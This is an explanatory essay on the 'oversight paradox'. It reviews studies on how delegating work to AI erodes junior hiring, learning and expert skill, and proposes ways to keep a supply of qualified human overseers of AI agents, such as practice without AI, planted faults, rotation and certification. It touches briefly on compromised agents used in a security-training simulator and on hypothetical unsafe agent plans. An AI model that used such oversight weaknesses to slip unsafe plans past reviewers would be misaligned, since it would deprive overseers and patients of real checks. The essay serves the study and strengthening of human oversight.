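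Taking over from a machine can require more skill than doing the job by hand did, because machines often fail when something unusual is happening, yet the operator now gets less practice. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills decline without use and that people gain a working knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results. She also warned that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack their skills.

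The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly argues that the better an AI system performs, the more work people give it, and the less they practise the judgement they need to supervise it. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

This opinion article has no data on lost skills. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts without cross-checking them, even when the information they needed was available. Those pilots may have trusted the machine too much, but that doesn't mean they had forgotten how to check it.

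The paradox also combines three losses that can happen separately. Employers may hire fewer beginners, each beginner may learn less, and experts may lose skills they no longer use. A hospital could keep hiring junior administrators but teach them very little, or hire only a few and train them very well. The losses take effect at different speeds. An expert might lose unused skills within months, but a hospital that hires no beginners in 2026 may not notice the effect until 2036, when it needs an experienced overseer.

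### Fewer beginners

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

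They found no sign of widespread job losses. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

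Firms created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so departures don't explain the gap. ProMarket describes a similar pattern in Sweden, where layoffs and resignations among workers of this age changed only about a quarter as much as hiring fell.

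The American declines occurred mostly in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to AI, not in those where they mainly use it for help. Agents make it easier to hand tasks over, so they could plausibly widen the gap.

#### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are descriptive and don't establish how much of the gap AI caused. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing can also make firms hire less. Remote work is another possible cause, since it may make beginners harder to train. The table shows how much employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth for the same age group in the least exposed fifth, after accounting for such differences.

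| What the estimate accounts for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| How common remote work is | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Education matters much more. Jobs for graduates may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also especially good at textbook knowledge, so accounting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. With all three factors included, the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant.

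The pandemic doesn't explain the gap very well. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, but by November 2022 they had fallen back to roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations, and they kept falling afterwards. A bigger reason for caution is that in a large national government survey, the gap was only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024 and could easily have been zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample.

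Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. Using online résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms, they identified 10,433 that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. Until 2022, junior employment at these adopters followed the same trend as at other firms. From early 2023 it fell behind, by about 9% after six quarters, while senior employment continued as before. Slower hiring again accounted for most of the gap. Adopters also began to drop AI-exposed tasks from their junior job advertisements.

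They also tested the interest-rate explanation and found no sign that junior employment at adopters reacts differently to changes in monetary policy. But firms that recruit AI specialists tend to be larger than others and may differ in other ways that nobody has measured.

The timing also casts doubt on automation as the direct cause, since the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, some of the lost jobs may come back. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the payroll figures monthly, thinks the declines before 2024 were probably due to other factors.

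Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI was still falling in 2026. ADP Research reported a drop of 4.3% in the year to June, and Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reported a drop of 3% in the year to July, the 34th month in a row of decline. In the Stanford lab's October update, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell over the previous year by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. But it also fell by 3.6% for young women in the least exposed fifth, which exposure to AI can't easily explain.

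#### Employed, but in another field

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used national survey data from June to August 2026 and found that unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. We might expect a rise if firms are hiring fewer young people for graduate jobs. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

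This is good evidence against a sudden crisis for graduates, but weaker evidence about the supply of overseers. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a job as a care worker counts as employed, even though she isn't learning to recognise a dangerous change to a database. The payroll figures are consistent with this possibility, since young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations, but they don't show whether individuals moved from one field to another.

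The cause of the hiring slowdown matters less for oversight than for the debate about AI and jobs. Someone who can't get hired as a junior administrator misses the same experience whether firms cut hiring because of interest costs or because they use agents. The cause mainly affects how long the slowdown is likely to last.

### Beginners who learn less

A hospital that keeps hiring juniors needs to know what they learn while an agent does much of their work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web page for a game resembling noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the code or adapt the examples themselves.

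The students then answered questions about their own code, mostly without seeing it. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their program with only the chatbot's help.

Students who used the agent built better programs and finished sooner, but they did much worse on the questions. Beginners with the agent produced code as accurate as stronger students' code but understood less of it, so a teacher or employer who saw only the programs could not have told the two groups apart.

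In the last task, the students who had used the agent did slightly better than the others. Balepur and colleagues attribute this small difference to two effects that roughly cancelled out. The agent's users started from better programs, which were easier to extend, but their weaker understanding made extending them harder. Among students whose first programs were equally good, the agent's users did worse.

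The experiment measured how well people understood a program they had just made, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere. Some questions also tested whether students remembered which elements their code contained. People remember more of what they typed themselves, but an overseer can usually look that up. One type of question was closer to reviewing a plan. Students saw a piece of their code and had to predict what a particular change would do. This was the only type on which the agent's users were not clearly worse.

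#### Learning to find bugs

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The assistant's users finished the tasks only slightly faster, and the difference could have been due to chance.

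The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone. This is a problem for oversight, because an assistant that prevents a beginner's mistakes also removes some of the practice she would get in recognising them. But the study covered only a single short session, and a programmer who used the library for a year might catch up.

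#### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Some people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used the assistant and still learned. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, had average scores of at least 65%, about the same as the group without AI. The average was less than 40% for people who left most of the coding or debugging to the assistant.

Balepur and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 27 students who had the agent. Students who approved its changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while those who let them through by sending the next request averaged 62%. Students who turned the requirements into technical instructions averaged 74%, compared with 65% for those who pasted the requirements in.

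These comparisons involve very few people, and they chose for themselves how to use the AI. Only seven students approved changes file by file, and they had scored higher on a web programming test before they started (71%, against 60% for the six who let changes through). Careful reviewing may have helped them understand the code, or people who already understood code may have found it easier to review carefully. Even the careful reviewers didn't match the average of the students who had written the code themselves.

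A larger experiment avoids the problem of people choosing their own method. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high school students to practise mathematics with no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Both chatbots greatly improved the students' practice work. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had received hints did about as well as the group without AI.

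The hints therefore prevented most of the harm, but they didn't leave students better at mathematics than ordinary practice did. A hospital also wants its agent to finish the migration, not to teach, and a junior administrator with a deadline has little reason to ask for hints. Balepur and colleagues found that students preferred the agent even though they knew they understood less with it. One student admitted to rarely reviewing the agent's changes despite knowing this would be "detrimental in the long run".

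### Experts who lose practice

Experienced workers have the skills that beginners may fail to learn, but they could lose them through lack of use. The most direct evidence comes from doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards. If the patients in the two periods were similar, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would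 previously have found one.

However, this was an observational study that compared different patients at different times, so the patients may not have been similar. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. Unless the AI made the doctors worse while they were using it, this suggests that something else had changed. The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

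Three months is also a short time for doctors who have each done more than 2,000 of these examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and so looked less carefully when it was off. They might recover lost attention much faster than lost knowledge, but the study didn't follow them for long enough to find out. A hospital would need to know which they had lost before deciding how to respond.

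A case from accounting shows the loss of knowledge more clearly. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm that had long used software to keep track of fixed assets, which includes working out how much value a machine loses each year. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they no longer knew how to do important parts of this work themselves.

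Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that relying on the software had made people complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped maintaining their own competence and checked its results less carefully. Managers became complacent too, because the work kept getting done. Neither group noticed the loss of expertise while the software was running, so asking experts whether they are still competent may be unreliable.

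The study covers one firm and relies mainly on interviews. Nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived, so we can't measure how much each of them forgot. The case does make Bainbridge's argument more concrete. Conventional software was enough to erode the accountants' expertise, though it covers a much narrower range of work than an AI agent can.

### Does fault-finding fade with the ability to do the work?

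An overseer may not need every skill that automation takes away. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when an AI system fails and detecting its errors. If a hospital administrator forgets the commands for copying a database, she can't take over from the agent in the middle of a migration, but she might still notice that it is about to delete the old database too early.

Airline pilots offer a rare chance to compare the two abilities, because they learn to fly by hand and then let automation do most of the flying. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position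 without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

So the pilots' ability to spot a fault seems to have faded more than their ability to fly. This doesn't apply directly to database work, because flying by hand is partly a physical skill, while copying a database and checking a plan for copying it are both mostly mental. But it is still evidence against the idea that experts who lose their practical skills will keep their judgement.

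The other studies don't settle the matter. The endoscopy study measured only detection, because finding adenomas was the doctors' task. In the accounting firm, people seem to have become worse at doing the work and at checking it together. The experiments with programmers lasted a few hours at most and involved people who were still learning, so they can't show how quickly an expert forgets. To find out, researchers would have to follow experts for years after they began delegating work to agents, regularly testing how well they did the work and how many planted faults they caught. The tests would also need to include sound plans, to count false alarms.

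### What the overseer of the hospital plan would lose

The three losses affect some kinds of knowledge more than others. Some of what an overseer needs to know is easy to write down, such as the rule that someone should test a backup before deleting the original (fault B). An administrator who hasn't moved a database for five years could relearn this rule in a minute or get it from a checklist. She would find it harder to recover her sense of which small discrepancies matter, because she built it by investigating hundreds of them.

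Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish tacit knowledge from codified knowledge, which people can learn from books. Employment has grown more slowly for young people in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, and faster for experienced people in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. This pattern is only suggestive, but it points to a difficulty for employers, because the routine, well-documented jobs that teach a junior administrator tacit knowledge are also the easiest to give to an agent. Each time the hospital gives an agent one of these jobs, it saves some money, but the junior learns a little less about how the hospital's databases go wrong.

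Knowledge of the agent is an exception, because people can gain it by working with agents. An overseer who learned her job this way might be quicker than an old-fashioned administrator to suspect the word "adjust" in fault C. But she would have had less chance to learn enough about databases to judge a change to the validation script.

Overseers can lose local knowledge without forgetting anything. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 users of coding agents, nearly all of them experienced programmers. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of their own code. They could remain excellent programmers and still not know what an agent had added last month.

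Fault D, the paused export that feeds the wards' drug-interaction alerts, is especially hard to catch for this reason. In the past, somebody at the hospital had to connect that export to the alerts, and she could have told an overseer about it years later. If an agent had connected them and nobody had read its log, people might never have known that the alerts depended on the export.

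## How a supply of supervisors could be kept up

Hospitals that want experienced overseers in the 2040s have to start training some of them now. If they train too few, they may not notice for years.

### How a shortage develops

The number of experts next year will be the number this year, minus those who leave, plus the juniors who qualify. Suppose a country's hospitals hire 100 junior database administrators a year, half of them qualify after eight years, and 5% of experts leave each year. The number of experts will settle at 1,000, because at that level 50 people join and 50 leave every year.

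Now suppose the hospitals cut their intake by 40%, to 60 juniors a year. The number of experts stays the same for eight years, because everyone who qualifies in that time started before the cut. After that, only 30 people qualify each year. Eighteen years after the cut, about 840 experts remain, and the number is still falling towards 600. If the hospitals then went back to hiring 100 juniors a year, the number would fall for another eight years, to about 760, before it began to recover.

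Whether this is a problem depends on how many experts the hospitals need. The table uses an assumed need of 800 at the time of the cut.

| Years after the cut | Experts available | Experts needed if demand grows 3% a year | Experts needed if demand shrinks 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,013 | 627 |
| 18 | 840 | 1,362 | 462 |
| 28 | 743 | 1,830 | 341 |

If demand grows, the shortage begins just before the cut has any effect, and most of the gap in year 18 would exist even without the cut. If demand stays at 800, the shortage begins after about 22 years. If demand shrinks, there is no shortage, and the hospitals were right to hire fewer people.

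In the long run, the number of experts equals the number of beginners who start each year, times the share who qualify, divided by the share of experts lost each year. If 60 beginners start each year, 40% qualify, and 7% of experts leave or lose their skill each year, the number of experts settles at about 340. Automation can worsen all three factors, since employers may hire fewer beginners, beginners may learn less, and experts may lose skills they don't use.

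With an intake of 60, hospitals could also get back to 1,000 experts by reducing the yearly loss from 5% to 3%. But the average expert would then have to stay for 33 years after qualifying instead of 20, so hospitals would probably need to hire more people too.

### Why employers may train too few people

The economist Gary Becker observed that firms have little reason to pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once she is trained. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, another economist, explains that many professions solved this problem by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can charge $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, and she accepts lower pay in return for her training. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that made it worth training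 her.

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when such an arrangement survives. As Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains, they assume that an apprentice has no money to pay for training and can't just promise to pay later, so she works in exchange for it. AI raises the floor, the level she must reach before her work is worth anything to her employer. It may also raise the ceiling, what she can produce with AI once she is fully trained. Garicano and Rayo find that if the ceiling is more than e (about 2.72) times the floor, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio there is no such guarantee, and further advances in AI could make training collapse.

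A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose the employer keeps everything the apprentice produces, but she can leave at any time and earn the value of what she can already do. She will leave early if he teaches her too fast, so he can let her productivity grow only as fast as the interest rate. At an interest rate of 10% a year, he gains most by quickly bringing her up to 1/e of an expert's output, or about 37%, and teaching her the rest gradually over ten years.

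If an expert produces $300,000 a year, the apprentice starts out producing about $110,000. An AI system that produces $100,000 by itself doesn't change this. But if it produces $200,000, the employer has to bring her up to that level before her work is worth anything to him, and he then has much less left to teach in exchange for her work. Training shrinks to about four years, and his total gain falls by about a quarter. Shorter training would help the supply of experts if employers still offered it, but some would decide it no longer covered the cost of recruiting and teaching a beginner.

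Overseers don't fit this calculation very well. Part of an overseer's value is the harm she prevents, and patients receive much of that benefit. A hospital that counted only what she produced might train too few overseers even if the ratio were well above e.

#### Who the juniors learn from

Whom juniors work for matters, as well as how many there are. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people are novices for one period of their lives and experts for the next. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices would pay a great deal to work for the best experts, but the most they can do is work for free, because they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't yet have.

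When machines take over more of the novices' tasks, output rises immediately. But the best experts need fewer novices, so some novices go to weaker experts, learn less and later become weaker teachers. With Ide's illustrative values, output jumps by 68% at first. After three periods of about ten years each, it is back to where it would have been without the new machines, and after four it is 16% lower. Every novice still has a job in this example, so a hospital could not detect the problem from its hiring figures alone.

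The result reverses if automation lets the best experts take on so many more projects that they need more novices overall. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that it doesn't show where the displaced juniors went. The assumption that novices copy their teacher's skill perfectly is also extreme. Even so, a hospital would be sensible to ask whether its best administrator is still training anyone.

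### Doing the work before reviewing it

When agents do the routine work, juniors could train by correcting them. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines such a career for call centres. Beginners would practise on the AI's output instead of customers' calls, and could move up from handling difficult cases to evaluating quality and eventually supervising operations. It is unclear whether firms will pay for such careers or just hire fewer juniors and hope to find senior judgement elsewhere.

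Starting with review has a weakness, because beginners seem to learn to find errors partly by making and fixing their own. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this "productive struggle" and raises the concern that AI will cut it short. A hospital could have each junior do the work first and review agents' plans later. For example, she might move 20 copies of old databases by hand, which at three days each would cost about a quarter of a year's salary.

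Working on copies puts no patient at risk but teaches her less. If she deleted a copy before testing the backup (fault B), she would find out the same day. But no doctor uses the copy, so nobody would complain if she mixed up the units in the laboratory results (fault A). A laboratory scientist would have to check her work. Nobody has tested whether people who train in this order go on to catch more unsafe plans.

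### Practice without the agent

Experts also need practice to keep their skills. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox recommends that institutions be required to provide regular work without AI, and says that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. The American rules are a little weaker than that suggests. According to *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines have to train pilots to perform certain manoeuvres by hand, such as recovering from a stall. On ordinary flights, the FAA only encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

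Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and steering an aircraft is a more physical skill than reviewing a plan.

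If people choose what to practise, they may neglect the skills that fade fastest. Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots and found that their mental skills had faded more than their hand control. Eleven of the pilots said they sometimes turned off the autopilot to stay sharp, but none ever practised navigating without the flight computer. Likewise, an administrator with a free afternoon might practise typing migration commands when she would gain more from working out why two databases don't match.

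The FAA also warns that familiar exercises may not show how skilled a pilot is, and recommends including unexpected ones. A hospital could have its administrators fix an unfamiliar faulty migration without an agent. Doing this one day a month would take about 5% of their working time. If that reduced the yearly loss of experts from 7% to 5%, an intake of 60 juniors would support 600 experts in the long run instead of about 430. That would be well worth the time, but nobody knows how much skill a day a month would preserve.

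### Planted faults

Overseers rarely see an unsafe plan, and they often don't find out when they have approved one. Airport security has the same problem, since very few passengers carry bombs. Many airports therefore use software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and immediately tells the screener whether a suspicious object was one of these pictures. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace this method's basic principles to earlier work on people who watched radar screens or inspected industrial products.

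Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million inserted threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They found that about 100 images per screener gave a fairly reliable score (0.7, where 1 is perfect), as long as screeners missed more than a tenth of the images on average. When a score has consequences for the screener, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. By the formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images, and reaching 0.9 nearly 390.

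The scores also helped predict which screeners would catch people carrying real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 undercover tests. This is good evidence that planted faults can measure how well someone detects danger, but not that they improve detection, because the study had no comparison group of screeners who never saw inserted images. The system also recorded only hits and misses, so we can't tell how often high-scoring screeners raised false alarms.

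An overseer who reads 9,000 plans a year might see nine unsafe ones. If her hospital planted faults in 3% of the plans, which is about the airport's rate, she would get quick feedback on another 270. The hospital would have a fairly reliable score for her after four or five months, and one reliable enough to use in decisions about her job after about 17 months.

Somebody would have to write those 270 plans, though many hospitals could share them. The plans would also have to look real. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the inserted images looked unrealistic. If most of the planted faults were premature deletions, overseers would get better at catching fault B and perhaps pay less attention to everything else. The hospital would also need to make sure an agent could never carry out a planted plan, even if an overseer approved it.

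Simulators can give people similar experience without involving real work. Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab, their platform with compromised agents, as a kind of flight simulator for security. More than 90% of users who perceived the risks said it had made them more cautious. But people who say they are more cautious may not catch more attacks, and they may raise more false alarms. To find out, researchers would have to test users again weeks later with both honest and compromised agents.

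### Rotation between operations and safety

A hospital could move people between running databases and reviewing agents' plans, perhaps every two years. Reviewers would still remember how to run databases, and administrators would have learned how that work can cause harm. Over time this could produce some of the people with both kinds of expertise, who are hard to hire.

There is little evidence for rotation. *Flying the Needles* recommends that long-haul pilots fly short routes more often, because they get too little practice, but the study didn't test whether this helps. Rotation can also lose local knowledge. If the only reviewer who knows that a nightly export feeds the drug-interaction alerts moves to another job, her successor may miss fault D. Having the two overlap for a month would help, though the hospital would be paying two people to do one job. Rotation also doesn't bring in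 juniors, so it can only slow the loss of experts.

### Certificates and explanations

According to CASRA, a Swiss research centre that develops tests for airport screeners, screeners have to pass an exam when they start and again at intervals. The European Union also requires extra training for those who detect too few of the inserted images. Similar rules for overseers would help specify the "necessary competence" that the EU AI Act requires but doesn't define.

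A certificate would at first make a shortage worse, because it would exclude experts who failed without training new ones. If only 70% of the 840 remaining experts passed, fewer than 600 could work as overseers. A certificate would also affect who pays for training. Employers would have less reason to train people, because rival hospitals could easily see whom to hire away. But trainees may accept lower pay while they learn, because the certificate would give them proof of their skill. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

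#### Explaining a proof on video

The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to find out whether people understand work that AI helped them produce. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) describes the committee's experimental rules for 2027. The committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

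The video requirement gives authors a reason to understand a proof even if AI wrote most of it. A hospital could easily do something similar by asking a junior to explain on video why a plan is safe before she approves it. If she had to say aloud why the agent should delete the old database in step 4, she might notice that the restore test doesn't come until step 5.

But an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, so live questions would be a harder test. The videos would also take time to watch. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, so watching a ten-minute video for each would take about 280 hours.

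Rules that protect busy experts can make it harder for beginners to learn. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, allows up to 20 papers per author in 2027, but only one from an author who has never published at a major conference in the field. This may be a reasonable way to limit how many papers need reviewing. But today's newcomers will have to review papers in ten years, and they learn partly by submitting their own work and receiving criticism.

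### Sharing the cost of training

All of these remedies cost money, and an employer who pays for them may lose the trained person to a rival. Kellogg Insight describes several ways to deal with this problem. Apprentices could agree to work for lower pay for a long time after their training, which would shift the cost to them. Governments could offer grants or loans. Universities could also prepare students better, so that they are worth more than AI alone on their first day. Better university preparation would help most with general principles, since no university can teach what one hospital's exports feed.

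Silicon Continent gives the example of Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. It also suggests that competing firms could pay for training together. If ten hospitals did this, none of them would lose its investment when an administrator moved to another member of the group. A hospital outside the group could still hire her without contributing to the cost of her training, so the arrangement works best if nearly everyone joins.

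Suppose a junior costs $30,000 a year more than her work is worth. Over eight years that comes to $240,000, and since only half of juniors qualify, each new expert costs $480,000. Replacing the 20 experts a year that the hospitals lost by cutting their intake would cost $9.6 million a year. That is a lot for one hospital but not much for a national health system. The money could still be wasted if the juniors spent those eight years just approving the AI's work.

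*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people learn by doing tasks, and managers use technology both to automate old tasks and to create new ones. No single firm takes into account how its choices affect what workers across the industry learn. When there is a lot to learn on the job, the same economy can go either of two ways. Cheaper technology may help managers create enough new tasks for beginners to keep learning, or it may automate the beginners' work until nobody learns anything.

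Afrouzi and colleagues conclude that a general tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage the creation of new tasks. They would tax the profits from automating tasks and subsidise spending on creating new ones at the same rate. This makes sense in theory, but a tax office would find it hard to apply. If the hospital's agent moves a database and an administrator then designs new checks with the same software, the office has to decide how much of the software counts as automation.

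### Could fluent outsiders fill the gap?

Interactional expertise might seem easier to maintain. An overseer who learned to talk about databases without migrating any would need no practice migrations, and one practitioner could help several such overseers learn. If 100 administrators still worked by hand, and each talked regularly with five different overseers, together they could support 500 fluent reviewers.

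Acquiring interactional expertise would still take years, and practitioners would have to spend time talking that they could have spent working or teaching juniors. Because this expertise depends on people who still do the work, maintaining 500 overseers would also require replacing the 100 administrators as they retired. If 5% left each year and half of juniors qualified, the hospital system would need to hire ten juniors a year. This is far fewer than 100, but a system that hired none would eventually lose its fluent overseers too.

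Fluency could therefore stretch a small supply of practitioners, though perhaps not as far as these figures imply. If the 100 administrators all stopped worrying about a certain kind of failure, the 500 people who learned from them probably would too. Fluent overseers also couldn't safely take over a half-finished migration, so some practitioners would have to be on call.

### If agents need fewer supervisors

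Better agents and automated checks could well make most supervisors unnecessary, in which case all this training would be wasteful. Silicon Continent points out that a single senior professional could oversee far more output with AI than before. In Epoch AI's *Not so simple macroeconomics of AI*, Garicano describes organising work so that agents do the routine tasks and experts deal with the exceptions. If hospitals' agents wrote ten times as many plans as today but automated checks cleared 95% of them, overseers would have half as many plans to read.

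Automated checking can go far in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. For its 2026 conference, STOC also offered authors an optional AI review of their papers' mathematical rigour, built on Google's Gemini model. Only the authors and the trial's organisers could see these reviews, so they didn't replace the committee's judgement. Even with a proof checker, people still have to decide whether a theorem expresses what they meant, and a hospital can't give a checker a complete formal definition of a safe plan.

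The exceptions that reach a person would also tend to be difficult. If each took four times as long to read, the hospitals would need twice as many hours of expert reading as today, even if experts read half as many plans. Garicano expects the skill needed to supervise AI to keep rising. Hospitals might therefore need fewer but more skilled overseers, who would be harder to train if no simpler plans were left to learn on.

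Training too many administrators is an easier mistake for hospitals to correct than training too few. A surplus wastes money, and some people spend years learning a job they won't get, but hospitals can reduce the intake the following year, and some of the surplus administrators can use their skills elsewhere. A shortage would take at least eight years to fix, and by then some of the best teachers may have retired. This is a good reason to keep a modest intake while demand is uncertain, though it doesn't justify training 100 people a year forever.

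Hospitals could also test an automated checker before relying on it, by planting the same faults in plans given to the checker and to their overseers. They could include plenty of safe plans and compare detection rates and false alarms. Some of the faults should depend on undocumented local knowledge, as fault D does. If the checker did as well as the overseers for several years, including on new kinds of faults, the hospitals would have good grounds to train fewer overseers. If they cut the intake before then and the checker proved inadequate, they could be left with too few overseers.
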